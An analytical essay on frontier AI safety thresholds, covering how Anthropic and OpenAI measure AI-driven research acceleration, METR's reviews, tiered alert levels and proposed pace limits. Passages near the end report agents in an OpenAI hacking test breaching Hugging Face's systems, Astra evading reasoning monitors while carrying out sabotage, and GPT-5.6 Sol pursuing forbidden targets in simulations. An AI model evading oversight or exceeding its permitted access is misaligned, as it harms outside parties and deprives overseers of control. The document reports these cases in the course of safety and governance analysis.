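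That estimate is about right on its own assumptions, which are that "several months" means six and that the pace stops rising at five times the old one. Six months at that pace is two and a half years of ordinary progress. The climb to five times would add the other half year if it took two months at an average of three times the old pace. A slower climb would add more. If the pace rose steadily over a year, the climb alone would contain three years of progress. But if "several" means three months, the time at five times the old pace contains only fifteen months of progress.

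The time horizon of AI models doubled about every 185 days in 2024, by ryan_greenblatt's estimate. At five times that pace, it would double every 37 days and grow about thirtyfold in six months, from today's 27 hours to more than 800. Models would pass the proposed two-month limit well before the six months were over.

The contributor also considers the lagging indicator unmeasurable, partly because OpenAI does not define a generational improvement or say how many months "several" is. That part of the criticism seems fair. The contributor then points out that Epoch AI's estimate of how fast algorithms improve has an uncertainty range of about threefold, and suggests that such errors could hide a fivefold acceleration. This is less convincing. A fivefold speed-up lasting half a year would be hard to miss, because it is larger than that range and because an error that affects old and new models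 equally cancels out when one rate is divided by another.

OpenAI also does not specify a test for a superhuman research agent. According to the same criticism, outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. OpenAI can also lower its required safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection, though it must say so publicly and remain more protective than the competitor.

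| Threshold | Required pace | Baseline | What else meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A model could double it | 2018–2024 | Nothing |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Observed or expected to double | The expected rate and the fastest extended rate, both without much help from AI | Models that can replace all its research staff |
| OpenAI, Critical | Five times, for several months | 2024 | A superhuman research agent |

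Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, comes much earlier than OpenAI's fivefold increase but is much harder to measure. Ordinary differences between models, or a good year for human researchers, could look like a doubling or hide one. OpenAI's threshold would be easier to recognise because progress would have sped up much more by then.

### What three months of measurement costs

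*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a common procedure. An auditor first chooses a measure of AI progress, then works out a baseline trend, and finally checks whether new models break it. The comparison is

acceleration = current rate of improvement / baseline rate of improvement

and it must cover at least three months. If an index used to rise 6 points a year and has risen 3 points in the last three months, the current rate is 12 points a year and the acceleration is 2. The paper presents this as a minimum standard that covers the wording of all three leading companies. It could not produce a similar standard for biological weapons, because the evidence was too thin.

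The minimum period prevents one unusually good release from triggering the threshold, but models keep improving during the wait. In three months, they make six months of ordinary progress at twice the old pace, and fifteen months at five times the old pace. Using an average also delays detection. If the pace doubles halfway through the three months, the measured acceleration is only 1.5 at the end of them, and it takes another six weeks to reach 2.

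Three months is also too short for a reliable measurement. A developer produces a new generation every two to four months, so the period may contain only one. METR's estimate for Anthropic used about a year of results and still had a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. With a quarter of the time and a quarter as many models, the interval would be roughly eight times as wide, assuming the errors for different models are independent. That interval could include both no acceleration and OpenAI's factor of five.

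A year of measurement is much better, but if progress is twice as fast as before, that year contains two years of progress at the old pace. A company can shorten the wait by including its unreleased models. Outsiders usually can't include those models, so they will probably recognise an acceleration later than the company.

### From "very low" risk to a threshold met

Anthropic ran into nearly all of these difficulties in 2026. In its February risk report, it judged the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research to be very low. In a review published in May, METR accepted this conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and crude answer options, and its own research had shown that people judge such things badly. Anthropic had also counted a missing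 answer as a no.

METR's other objection matters more for the timing of a threshold. Anthropic had mostly argued that its models could not fully automate research, but METR pointed out that AI could speed research up substantially before it could fully automate it. METR recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion partly because nobody had reported Opus 4.6 automating any important field since its release. That is reasonable evidence, but no company can have it before releasing a model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

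Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in that version was a factor of just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic also called it "plausible" that the true factor exceeded two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

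"Less than two" is correct for 1.97, but a reader probably wouldn't guess how close the company was to its threshold. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is about 1.5 percent, and no existing measure of AI progress is that accurate.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that it had not. Almost four months after 15 July, the people with the best evidence still couldn't be sure whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by that date, so METR had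 not caught the company hiding a crossing.

### The November figures

METR published its wider assessment of Anthropic on the same day, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. METR's researchers, the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They used Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, that score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

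Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's older models scored too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests. The tasks also had clear answers, so the pace of progress on messier work could be quite different.

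Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that more recent, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model, to 1.9. Someone who saw only the public models could argue that capabilities had jumped once, with Mythos, and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a factor of about 1.7 from AI alone. That seems to meet the threshold in Anthropic's policy, which requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

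The public has to take much of this on trust, though. Anthropic had faced the same question in the spring, when Mythos Preview came out well ahead of the trend. It interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public.

The choice of baseline could matter even more. METR compared the current pace with an average over nineteen months, but Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest extended progress without much help from AI. Anthropic was fairly confident that progress had sped up during 2025 mostly for reasons other than AI's help, and METR also thought other factors had probably contributed late that year. If some of that faster progress belongs in the baseline, the acceleration is less than 1.9.

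Cotra nevertheless concluded from the two documents that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Someone with the same public evidence could reasonably disagree, because the central estimate is slightly below two even with the more generous baseline.

### The prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it announced its own decision in the prospectus for investors, which American law requires to describe the risks. Zinner compared three versions.

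In the first filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy, though it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones.

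Anthropic's system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated one day earlier. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also thought the model was not close to being able to replace the company's research staff.

The two statements are compatible, because a company can expect the models it is building to double its pace even if its newest finished model has not done so. But someone who read only the system card would have thought the threshold had not yet been reached, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

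Making the announcement in a prospectus may also have affected its timing. A company that leaves a serious risk out of a prospectus can face lawsuits from its investors, so its lawyers have good reason to mention the risk early. A company faces no comparable consequence if it is slow to declare that it has reached a threshold in its own voluntary policy.

### Measured late or forecast in private

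Anthropic could make the November determination only because of the word "expect". Without it, the company would have had to wait until finished models showed a doubled pace, and by then its researchers would already have been using them. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that much of its evidence came from "lagging indicators".

A forecast can give early enough warning only if it is right, and outside forecasters had expected much less acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, who studies the pace of AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Lifland and colleagues, who had published some of the best-known forecasts of fast progress, called the result very unexpected. If Anthropic had relied on any of these forecasts, it would have declared the threshold met too late.

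Anthropic has better information than they do, but it has also admitted to missing an acceleration. Outsiders can't examine the forecast behind its decision because Anthropic did not publish which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner notes that METR listed forecasts for future models among the things it could not describe because of Anthropic's redactions.

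Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". They protect the company's commercial secrets, but there is also a safety reason for them. Detailed evidence of how a company doubled its pace might well help a competitor do the same, which would leave everyone less time for safeguards. The evidence that would best justify a research-acceleration threshold can therefore be unusually risky to publish.

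Letting a few outsiders see the evidence partly solves the problem. METR took no payment from Anthropic. The company could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether important findings depended on the missing material. Without the reviews, "not yet by a factor of 2" would have been the only official figure the public had for the summer. But METR's access was limited, Anthropic had agreed to it voluntarily, and the reviews of the models of 15 July came out in November. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the unredacted report, which would at least let people the company did not choose see the evidence.

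A company could also give an evaluator its forecasts in advance, and the evaluator could later publish how accurate they were. That would not show whether the current forecast is right, but after a few rounds outsiders would know how much to trust the next one. At two to four months per generation, those rounds might take a year, which is a long time if the company forecasts that the pace of progress will double. A rule that made developers wait before using a new model to build the next would avoid much of this delay, because nobody would first have to prove that progress was accelerating.

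### What Anthropic did next

In the filing that announced the determination, Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and promised further reports. It did not announce a pause or any new safeguard.

Anthropic's policy does contain plans for this threshold. The company intends to complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. It wants to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It plans systematic checks of whether its models have dangerous goals, and wants its own testers to become better at breaking its safeguards than all participants in its public bug-bounty programme combined. An outside expert is supposed to review its reports on this work.

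These are mostly long projects, so a company that waits until it reaches the threshold to start them will start late. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. Under them, a developer at this threshold should be able to make a strong argument that even top-tier states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that neither could its own employees, including the chief executive. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard unilaterally.

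The policy's stronger obligations apply to "highly capable" models, those that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold. If a risk report covers such a model and leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version. But Anthropic had determined that the threshold was met while also concluding that its newest model had not met it, so the policy, read literally, did not yet require this review for any released model. The pledge to delay also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic is about to develop, but when Anthropic is in the lead, the pledge applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

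Reaching the threshold therefore required little immediate action, which may have made it easier to declare. Karnofsky had felt enormous pressure to find that models were below a threshold when the alternative was a long pause. In November, Anthropic could admit that it had reached one of its most serious thresholds without having to stop anything. If that is part of why it did so, a company may be more honest about a threshold when reaching it requires less action. The public would then get an earlier warning but less protection.

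Anthropic also had strong commercial reasons to continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the original prospectus as a plan to have AI improve its own successors, with a warning that the company would lose to its competitors if it failed. He also concludes that Anthropic would not slow down alone. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's commitments to pay for computing had reached $895.4 billion by early November. One week after the determination, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set a price range of $70 to $78 per share. The company planned to sell about 801 million shares, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion.

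By the end of November, Anthropic had put off training its next model and paused the general release of advanced ones. It is unclear how much the threshold influenced these decisions. Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, and the policy did not clearly require either step.

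## Tiered levels and early-warning triggers

A company with a single threshold has to tie its whole response to one level of capability. If it sets several thresholds, it can start with something easy, such as extra testing, and leave more burdensome measures until a model is closer to being dangerous. Google DeepMind and OpenAI build their policies this way, and Anthropic did until February 2026.

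### A cheap response early, a costly one late

In the earlier illustration, the danger arises at a time horizon of 333 hours, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and the company tests its models every three months. If the safeguards need a year of preparation and then three months of finishing, the company has to start preparing 18 months before the danger arises, allowing for the three months between tests. The horizon doubles five times in 18 months, so the trigger for preparation has to be a horizon of about 10 hours. The trigger for finishing can be about 105 hours.

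The company could therefore set a lower level at 10 hours to start preparing safeguards and an upper level at 105 hours to complete them and switch them on. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the lower level in February 2026, and the frontier is still about seven months from the upper one, so a company that started preparing in February would be on schedule.

The lower level is no higher than a single early threshold would have to be. Splitting the response into stages doesn't shorten the work, so the company still has to start 18 months ahead, when the models look harmless. But at that point it only has to assign some engineers to a project, which it can do without convincing a government or stopping its own research.

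False alarms are also easier to tolerate when they lead only to further tests. With the uncertain test described earlier, a trigger at 8 hours fires on 84 percent of harmless 16-hour models. If each alarm meant a three-month halt at a hypothetical cost of $5 billion, no company would keep such a trigger for long. If each alarm instead meant a $5 million round of further tests, a thousand false alarms would cost as much as one needless halt.

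Companies can also run the tests in stages. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic suggested giving a model a simple multiple-choice test first and running the thorough evaluation only if the model did well. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable, also begins with cheap preliminary tests and places "pre-hazard" thresholds before the hazard thresholds.

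### Alert thresholds and safety buffers

Google DeepMind's system is the most explicit attempt to get a warning before a model reaches a critical level. When it introduced the system, Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run its "early warning evaluations" often enough to provide that warning. Under the current version, staff fully assess each new frontier model before its first release outside the company, and assess later versions if they have changed enough to matter. A model that reaches an alert threshold may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When this happens, staff and outside experts judge how close the model is to the critical level and how much risk it poses, then draw up a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards.

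The gap between the alert and the critical level has to cover the progress made between assessments. Suppose the critical level is 64 hours and assessments are six months apart. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of 1.8 between assessments, so the alert should be at 35 hours or below. If the doubling time falls to 3.6 months, the factor is 3.2 and the alert should be at 20 hours. A company that kept the alert at 35 hours would get no alert from a 30-hour model, and by the next assessment the frontier could be at 95 hours.

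Google DeepMind has a provision for testing more often, or adjusting its alert thresholds, if the rate of progress suggests that its "safety buffer is no longer adequate". That is the right response to faster progress, but it depends on somebody noticing the change, and reliable evidence of that takes months to collect. The company also doesn't give the size of the buffer where it explains how alerts work, so outsiders can't check whether it was adequate to begin with.

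Other companies are no more precise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve company policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The researchers, most of them at SaferAI, accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. But a company that adopted its competitors' best existing practices would score 54 percent, so the field's youth only partly explains the low scores.

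Developers can also adjust an alert threshold in the wrong direction. If Google DeepMind's staff conclude that a model is still far from the critical level and that its risks are acceptable, they may update the alert threshold. Sometimes this will be correct, because an alert that fires on every model is useless. Suppose again that harmless 16-hour models and dangerous 64-hour models are equally common. An alarm at a measured 8 hours raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 50 percent to only 54 percent, while an alarm at 32 hours raises it to 84 percent. Staff would be right to treat the 8-hour alarm as weak evidence of danger, but they may also skip the further tests, which are the only reason to have such an early alarm.

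There is little evidence that companies ignore repeated alerts. The worry is based mostly on how people respond to other alarms, and on the fact that the same company sets the alert level, investigates when it is reached and decides whether to move it.

Anthropic's first policy measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the amount of computing a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. Anthropic promised to test its models each time effective compute grew fourfold, even in the middle of a training run, and aimed to design the tests to trigger at one sixth of the level it was worried about. In the worst case, a model would fall just short of the trigger at one test and reach two thirds of the worrying level by the next. The remaining factor of 1.5 allowed training to continue while staff ran the tests.

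If a model triggered the early warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to stop training while staff analysed the risk. Staff could decide that the test had been too cautious, but then they had to write new tests and amend the published policy before training resumed. If the model was close to the next level, training stayed paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put the required security in place. If the model had already passed it, the company would lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them. Google DeepMind doesn't attach such a pause to an alert, so it can raise an alert threshold more easily.

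Measuring the interval between tests in effective compute has an advantage when progress is fast, because the tests come closer together in time. At the ninefold annual growth that Anthropic uses as an example, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. If the rate of progress doubles, it takes less than four. But the sixfold buffer also shrinks, from about ten months to five. Engineers don't build safeguards faster just because models improve faster, so a buffer that was long enough one year may be too short the next.

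By May 2025, Anthropic had dropped the sixfold figure and required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in training or six months of accumulated improvements to a finished model, whichever came first. Ideally, staff would finish the assessment within about a month, during which the time horizon now grows by about 21 percent. If a model was just below a threshold, the company could limit the next increase in training to less than fourfold. Taking smaller steps near a threshold is probably a better response to a vague warning than ignoring it or halting.

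In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked" levels, which are lower than its critical levels and have lighter requirements. A model at a tracked level needs an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards. A model at a critical level also needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The company has tracked levels for biological and similar weapons and for models that might evade human oversight, but none for cyberattacks.

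### Abilities that come first

An early warning can be a lower score on the test for a dangerous capability, or it can be a precursor capability, which is a simpler ability that tends to appear before the dangerous one.

Anthropic's 2025 policy used an early-warning trigger for AI research, which was the ability to carry out a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. The company considered it safe to conclude that a model without this ability couldn't automate research. By the time a model had it, Anthropic aimed to have its ASL-3 security in place or nearly so. It would also publish an update and start testing for the full research threshold.

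This precursor seems to have given useful notice. By METR's measure, the longest time horizon was about two hours in the summer of 2025 and about 12 hours in February 2026. Anthropic stated in its share prospectus on 10 November 2026 that it had determined its research threshold was met, about nine months after Opus 4.6 passed the eight-hour mark. The comparison is rough because Anthropic redefined the threshold in between and METR's figures require success only half the time. Still, those nine months are about three times the 87 days Anthropic took to finish and switch on its ASL-3 safeguards.

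A precursor is reliable only if the dangerous ability depends on it. If it merely tends to come first, the order can change, as it did when models learned to answer expert questions before they could count the objects in a picture. OpenAI looked for dependence by studying earlier cyberattacks that had caused severe harm. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that all of them required three skills: finding advanced and usable flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI paired each skill with a test and set a "canary threshold" for each test.

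A model that lacks one of these skills probably can't carry out such an attack. A model that passes all three tests might still be unable to, because the tests are easier than a real attack. The simulated networks, for example, have no defenders who might interrupt it. OpenAI therefore calls success on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for its High level. The judgment that success is necessary is based on how human attackers work. An AI that could attempt millions of attacks at little cost might succeed with less consistency than a human gang needs.

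### When one model passes two levels

A lower level gives warning of a higher one only if some model reaches the first but not the second. If capability doubles every 3.6 months and models are six months apart, each model is about 3.2 times as capable as the one before. If two levels are a factor of two apart, one model may fall short of both and the next may exceed both.

The chance of this depends on how often new models arrive. The table assumes steady growth, perfect tests, and levels set without knowing how capable the next models will be.

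| Time between models | Growth per model | Chance of skipping, levels 2× apart | Chance of skipping, levels 4× apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5× | 0% | 0% |
| 4 months | 2.2× | 10% | 0% |
| 6 months | 3.2× | 40% | 0% |
| 12 months | 10× | 70% | 40% |

The leading companies now produce a new generation of models every two to four months, so skipping a level is less likely than the six-month figure suggests. But two levels that differ by a factor of two are still reached 3.6 months apart on average, however many models arrive in between. A company that wants at least six months between levels needs them to differ by a factor of more than 3.2, and one that wants a year needs a factor of ten.

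Real progress is also less steady than the table assumes. One of OpenAI's precursor tests uses "capture the flag" exercises, which require breaking into a system and retrieving hidden text. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), the score rose from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Alarms set at 40, 50 and 60 percent would all have gone off between these two measurements.

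Testing models during training partly addresses the risk of skipping a level, since a model that finishes far above a level must pass through it on the way. Anthropic's 2023 policy required this testing. But a half-trained model may score below its underlying ability because it hasn't yet had the later stages of training that make it useful. Anthropic's 2025 policy also required a second assessment whenever a model moved up a level, to confirm that it didn't belong one level higher still. This can catch a skipped level, but only after the company has lost the months it would have spent preparing for it.

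Each level is also subject to the same measurement error as a single threshold. If a typical error is one doubling and two levels are a factor of two apart, a model exactly at the lower level has a 16 percent chance of scoring above the upper one. If the levels are a factor of four apart, the chance falls to 2 percent. Adding levels therefore makes a scale look more precise without adding information about the model.

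OpenAI's first High rating in cybersecurity may have depended on a small difference in test scores. OpenAI kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough, then rated its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High. The two models scored 87 and 90 percent on OpenAI's consistency test. The test ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be luck. The models also did equally well at capture the flag, though results from the simulated networks may have contributed to the decision.

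A wrong answer there would have done little harm because the High rating's requirements were light, but the same error at a level that required a halt would have been much more serious.

### OpenAI's cybersecurity levels in practice

OpenAI's two cybersecurity levels are the best test of tiers so far, because its models have now reached both. A model is High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. To be Critical, it must be able to attack hardened targets without human help.

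OpenAI anticipated that its models would reach High, the lower level. In the November 2025 *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, it rated that model below High but expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". By 10 December it was planning as though each new model could reach High. It repeated its forecast in the *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card*, and on 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High. Issuing two similar warnings had evidently not led the company to relax.

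OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High level, but it acted because the model had passed all three canary thresholds and it could no longer rule the possibility out. Outside testing suggested that the warning came early. According to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, GPT-5.3-Codex did well on narrow, well-defined tasks but completed none of the scenarios in the CyScenarioBench test, and it was weak at long-range planning and avoiding detection.

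According to *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automated monitors to send suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. It expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic. Because these safeguards were mild, the company lost little even if the model was not truly High.

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical level. OpenAI therefore had six months' warning from the lower level, or almost seven counting to 1 September, when it found that Astra did meet the Critical level. If the time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would have grown 3.2-fold in those six months.

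OpenAI got better evidence in August. Astra got a perfect score on a test of its ability to turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws recently disclosed in V8, a component that runs code in web browsers. During that test, Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. In sessions led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer behind it.

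Safeguards against misuse were fairly good by then, and OpenAI had strengthened them with each release since February. It had added classifiers for GPT-5.6 that inspect a model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse, and for Astra it concentrated on the model's own refusals. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. There were further layers of safeguards behind the refusals.

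OpenAI was much less ready for what a model might do during the company's own research. Before any model had been rated Critical, agents running one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, took part in the breach, and that an unreleased model, since deactivated, played a key role.

OpenAI's framework explains part of this gap. Its High level requires safeguards before release, while only its Critical level requires them during development. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach, but those safeguards include refusals, and a test of hacking ability needs a model that doesn't refuse. The test lacked a secure enclosure. A lower level that also required an enclosure would have dealt with the danger, and February would have been early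 enough to build one.

OpenAI later explained that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every use of models with tools. After the breach, it paused any research run that could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. It isolated risky work from other systems and introduced monitoring that should alert staff within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as the activity it covers.

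Many of Astra's training and testing jobs were still paused on 18 August because they didn't meet the new standard. The largest training run restarted on 28 August, but OpenAI was still holding back some smaller ones on 1 September. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that the company was releasing Astra broadly. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work.

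Only four weeks had passed since OpenAI first suspected that Astra was Critical. This may be a success for tiers, since six months of work on the lower level let the company finish the rest quickly. Or the company may have settled for the standard it could meet in four weeks. Outsiders can't easily tell, because OpenAI wrote the requirements, did the work and judged the result.

One safeguard had weakened in the meantime. OpenAI relies heavily on monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and it found that Astra could control that reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could. When researchers told Astra to evade the internal monitors, it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage. But Astra followed security restrictions far better in ordinary tests. In simulations based on the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went after forbidden targets 56 percent of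 the time, and Astra never did. A company that prepares for the next level by improving today's safeguards still has to check that they work on the model that reaches it.

The case supports tiers for misuse, where the less demanding level led to steady work on the right problem. For the company's own research, the tier applied early enough but required the wrong measures. More levels between High and Critical would have fixed that only if one of them had required isolated test environments.

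### Upper levels that stay blank

A lower level is most useful if the company knows what it is preparing for. Yet OpenAI defined its stronger requirements for research environments in the weeks after the breach, when it already had a model that might be Critical. Google DeepMind says it may choose the specific safeguards only when a model reaches a level, because it can't always anticipate what will be appropriate. Stelling and colleagues found that companies across the industry tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance.

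Anthropic had tried to prevent this by promising in 2023 to define each level in advance. It withdrew that promise in March 2025, saying that dangerous abilities don't naturally come grouped in levels. Two months later, its policy still said only that a model able to substantially help a state's weapons programme would probably need the protections of ASL-4, with details to follow.

Distant levels are vague partly because companies can't yet know what they should require. In 2023, nobody could have listed the right controls for a model that finds unknown flaws in browsers. But a company that waits to define a level until its next model has almost reached it knows exactly which requirements would delay the release. Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that made compliance easy, but it decided against this because it would have undermined the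 spirit of the policy. Another company might choose the easier definitions, and its published levels would look just as orderly.

Anthropic stopped specifying escalating levels of safeguards. GovAI reads this as a judgment that anything beyond the next level is "overly rigid", but in its current policy Anthropic applies that phrase more narrowly, to fixed lists of controls for future models. Anthropic still names several capability thresholds, including two for chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and a higher one for new types. At the higher thresholds, it now asks a developer for a strong argument that specified kinds of attacker could not cause a catastrophe.

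There is a good case for naming the attacker to defend against rather than listing security controls years ahead. A list can commit engineers to the wrong project, but a team that knows it has to keep out a foreign intelligence service can start work without knowing every control it will need.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can check whether a company has installed a listed control far more easily than whether its argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment is, and it thinks outside bodies should ultimately judge these arguments. Until such bodies exist, dropping the lists gives companies more freedom without giving the public a new way to check on them. The loss in February was modest because the lists for the upper levels had been nearly empty.

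Defenders of tiers can argue that some warning is better than none, even if the levels are uneven and the upper ones are blank. This argument is reasonable when safeguards take months to build, since OpenAI's six months of warning clearly helped.

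## Thresholds that move, and limits on pace instead of level

A tier is still a fixed level that somebody has to choose in advance. Several proposals try to avoid that choice. The threshold could move as models improve, or developers could slow down at whatever level they have reached. They could also drop thresholds and argue before each step that it is safe enough.

### Lines that follow the frontier

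A frontier-relative threshold covers models according to how close they are to the best ones. For example, a law could cover every model less than a year behind the frontier. The longest time horizon is now 27 hours, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, so the best models of a year ago had horizons about a tenth as long. The law would therefore apply from about 2.7 hours upwards today, and from 27 hours next year, without being amended.

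A threshold set relative to the best current models suits a rule about who has to test models, publish a framework or admit inspectors. New dangers usually appear first in the strongest models, and the rule exempts small developers with older models. Such a threshold is much less useful for deciding when to act, because it would cover the best models whether all of them were dangerous or none were.

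The bottom edge causes more trouble. Suppose a model with a 27-hour time horizon can help a novice make a weapon. The law covers it today, when only a few companies could build it. In just over a year, the law would no longer cover the same model, although it would be as dangerous as before and many more developers could build one. A legislature could permanently cover any model above 27 hours, but that would be a fixed threshold again.

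*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a proposal on the forum LessWrong, also needs both a relative and an absolute threshold. It would require a testing period for any model "substantially more capable" than the last model that completed one. To spare harmless models, it adds an absolute floor, which somebody has to set.

### Reviewing the line on a schedule

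A legislature could instead keep a fixed line and promise to review it every year. This helps with outdated tests, but at the current pace the frontier grows tenfold between annual reviews, compared with 1.8-fold between quarterly ones.

Frequent reviews also give the threshold more chances to drift upwards. Reviewers will see that the models that seemed worrying last year now have millions of users and have caused no catastrophe, and will be tempted to set the new threshold well above today's best model. If they reset it each January to more than ten times the frontier, no model will ever reach it, even though each revision may look reasonable. Anthropic's threshold for AI research can drift without anyone revising it, because a long period of fast progress by human researchers now raises the pace that counts as a doubling.

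Tying revisions to evidence instead of the calendar would help. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as confidence in safety improves and as people become more capable. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before continuing. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but has not said where the limit should be or what would count as passing.

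A threshold of this kind can drift only if the check is too easy. Reviewers could guard against that by lowering the threshold whenever they are worried and raising it only after publishing the evidence that persuaded them.

### A common limit on training loss

OpenAI also has pretraining loss in mind as a measure for such limits. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress.

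Pretraining is the phase in which a model learns to predict text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The loss measures how badly it does on text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, the loss over *N* tokens is

loss = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

where *p*ₙ belongs to the last token. Perplexity is the same quantity without the logarithm, so researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity". A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, using natural logarithms, and a perplexity of 2. It would be as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

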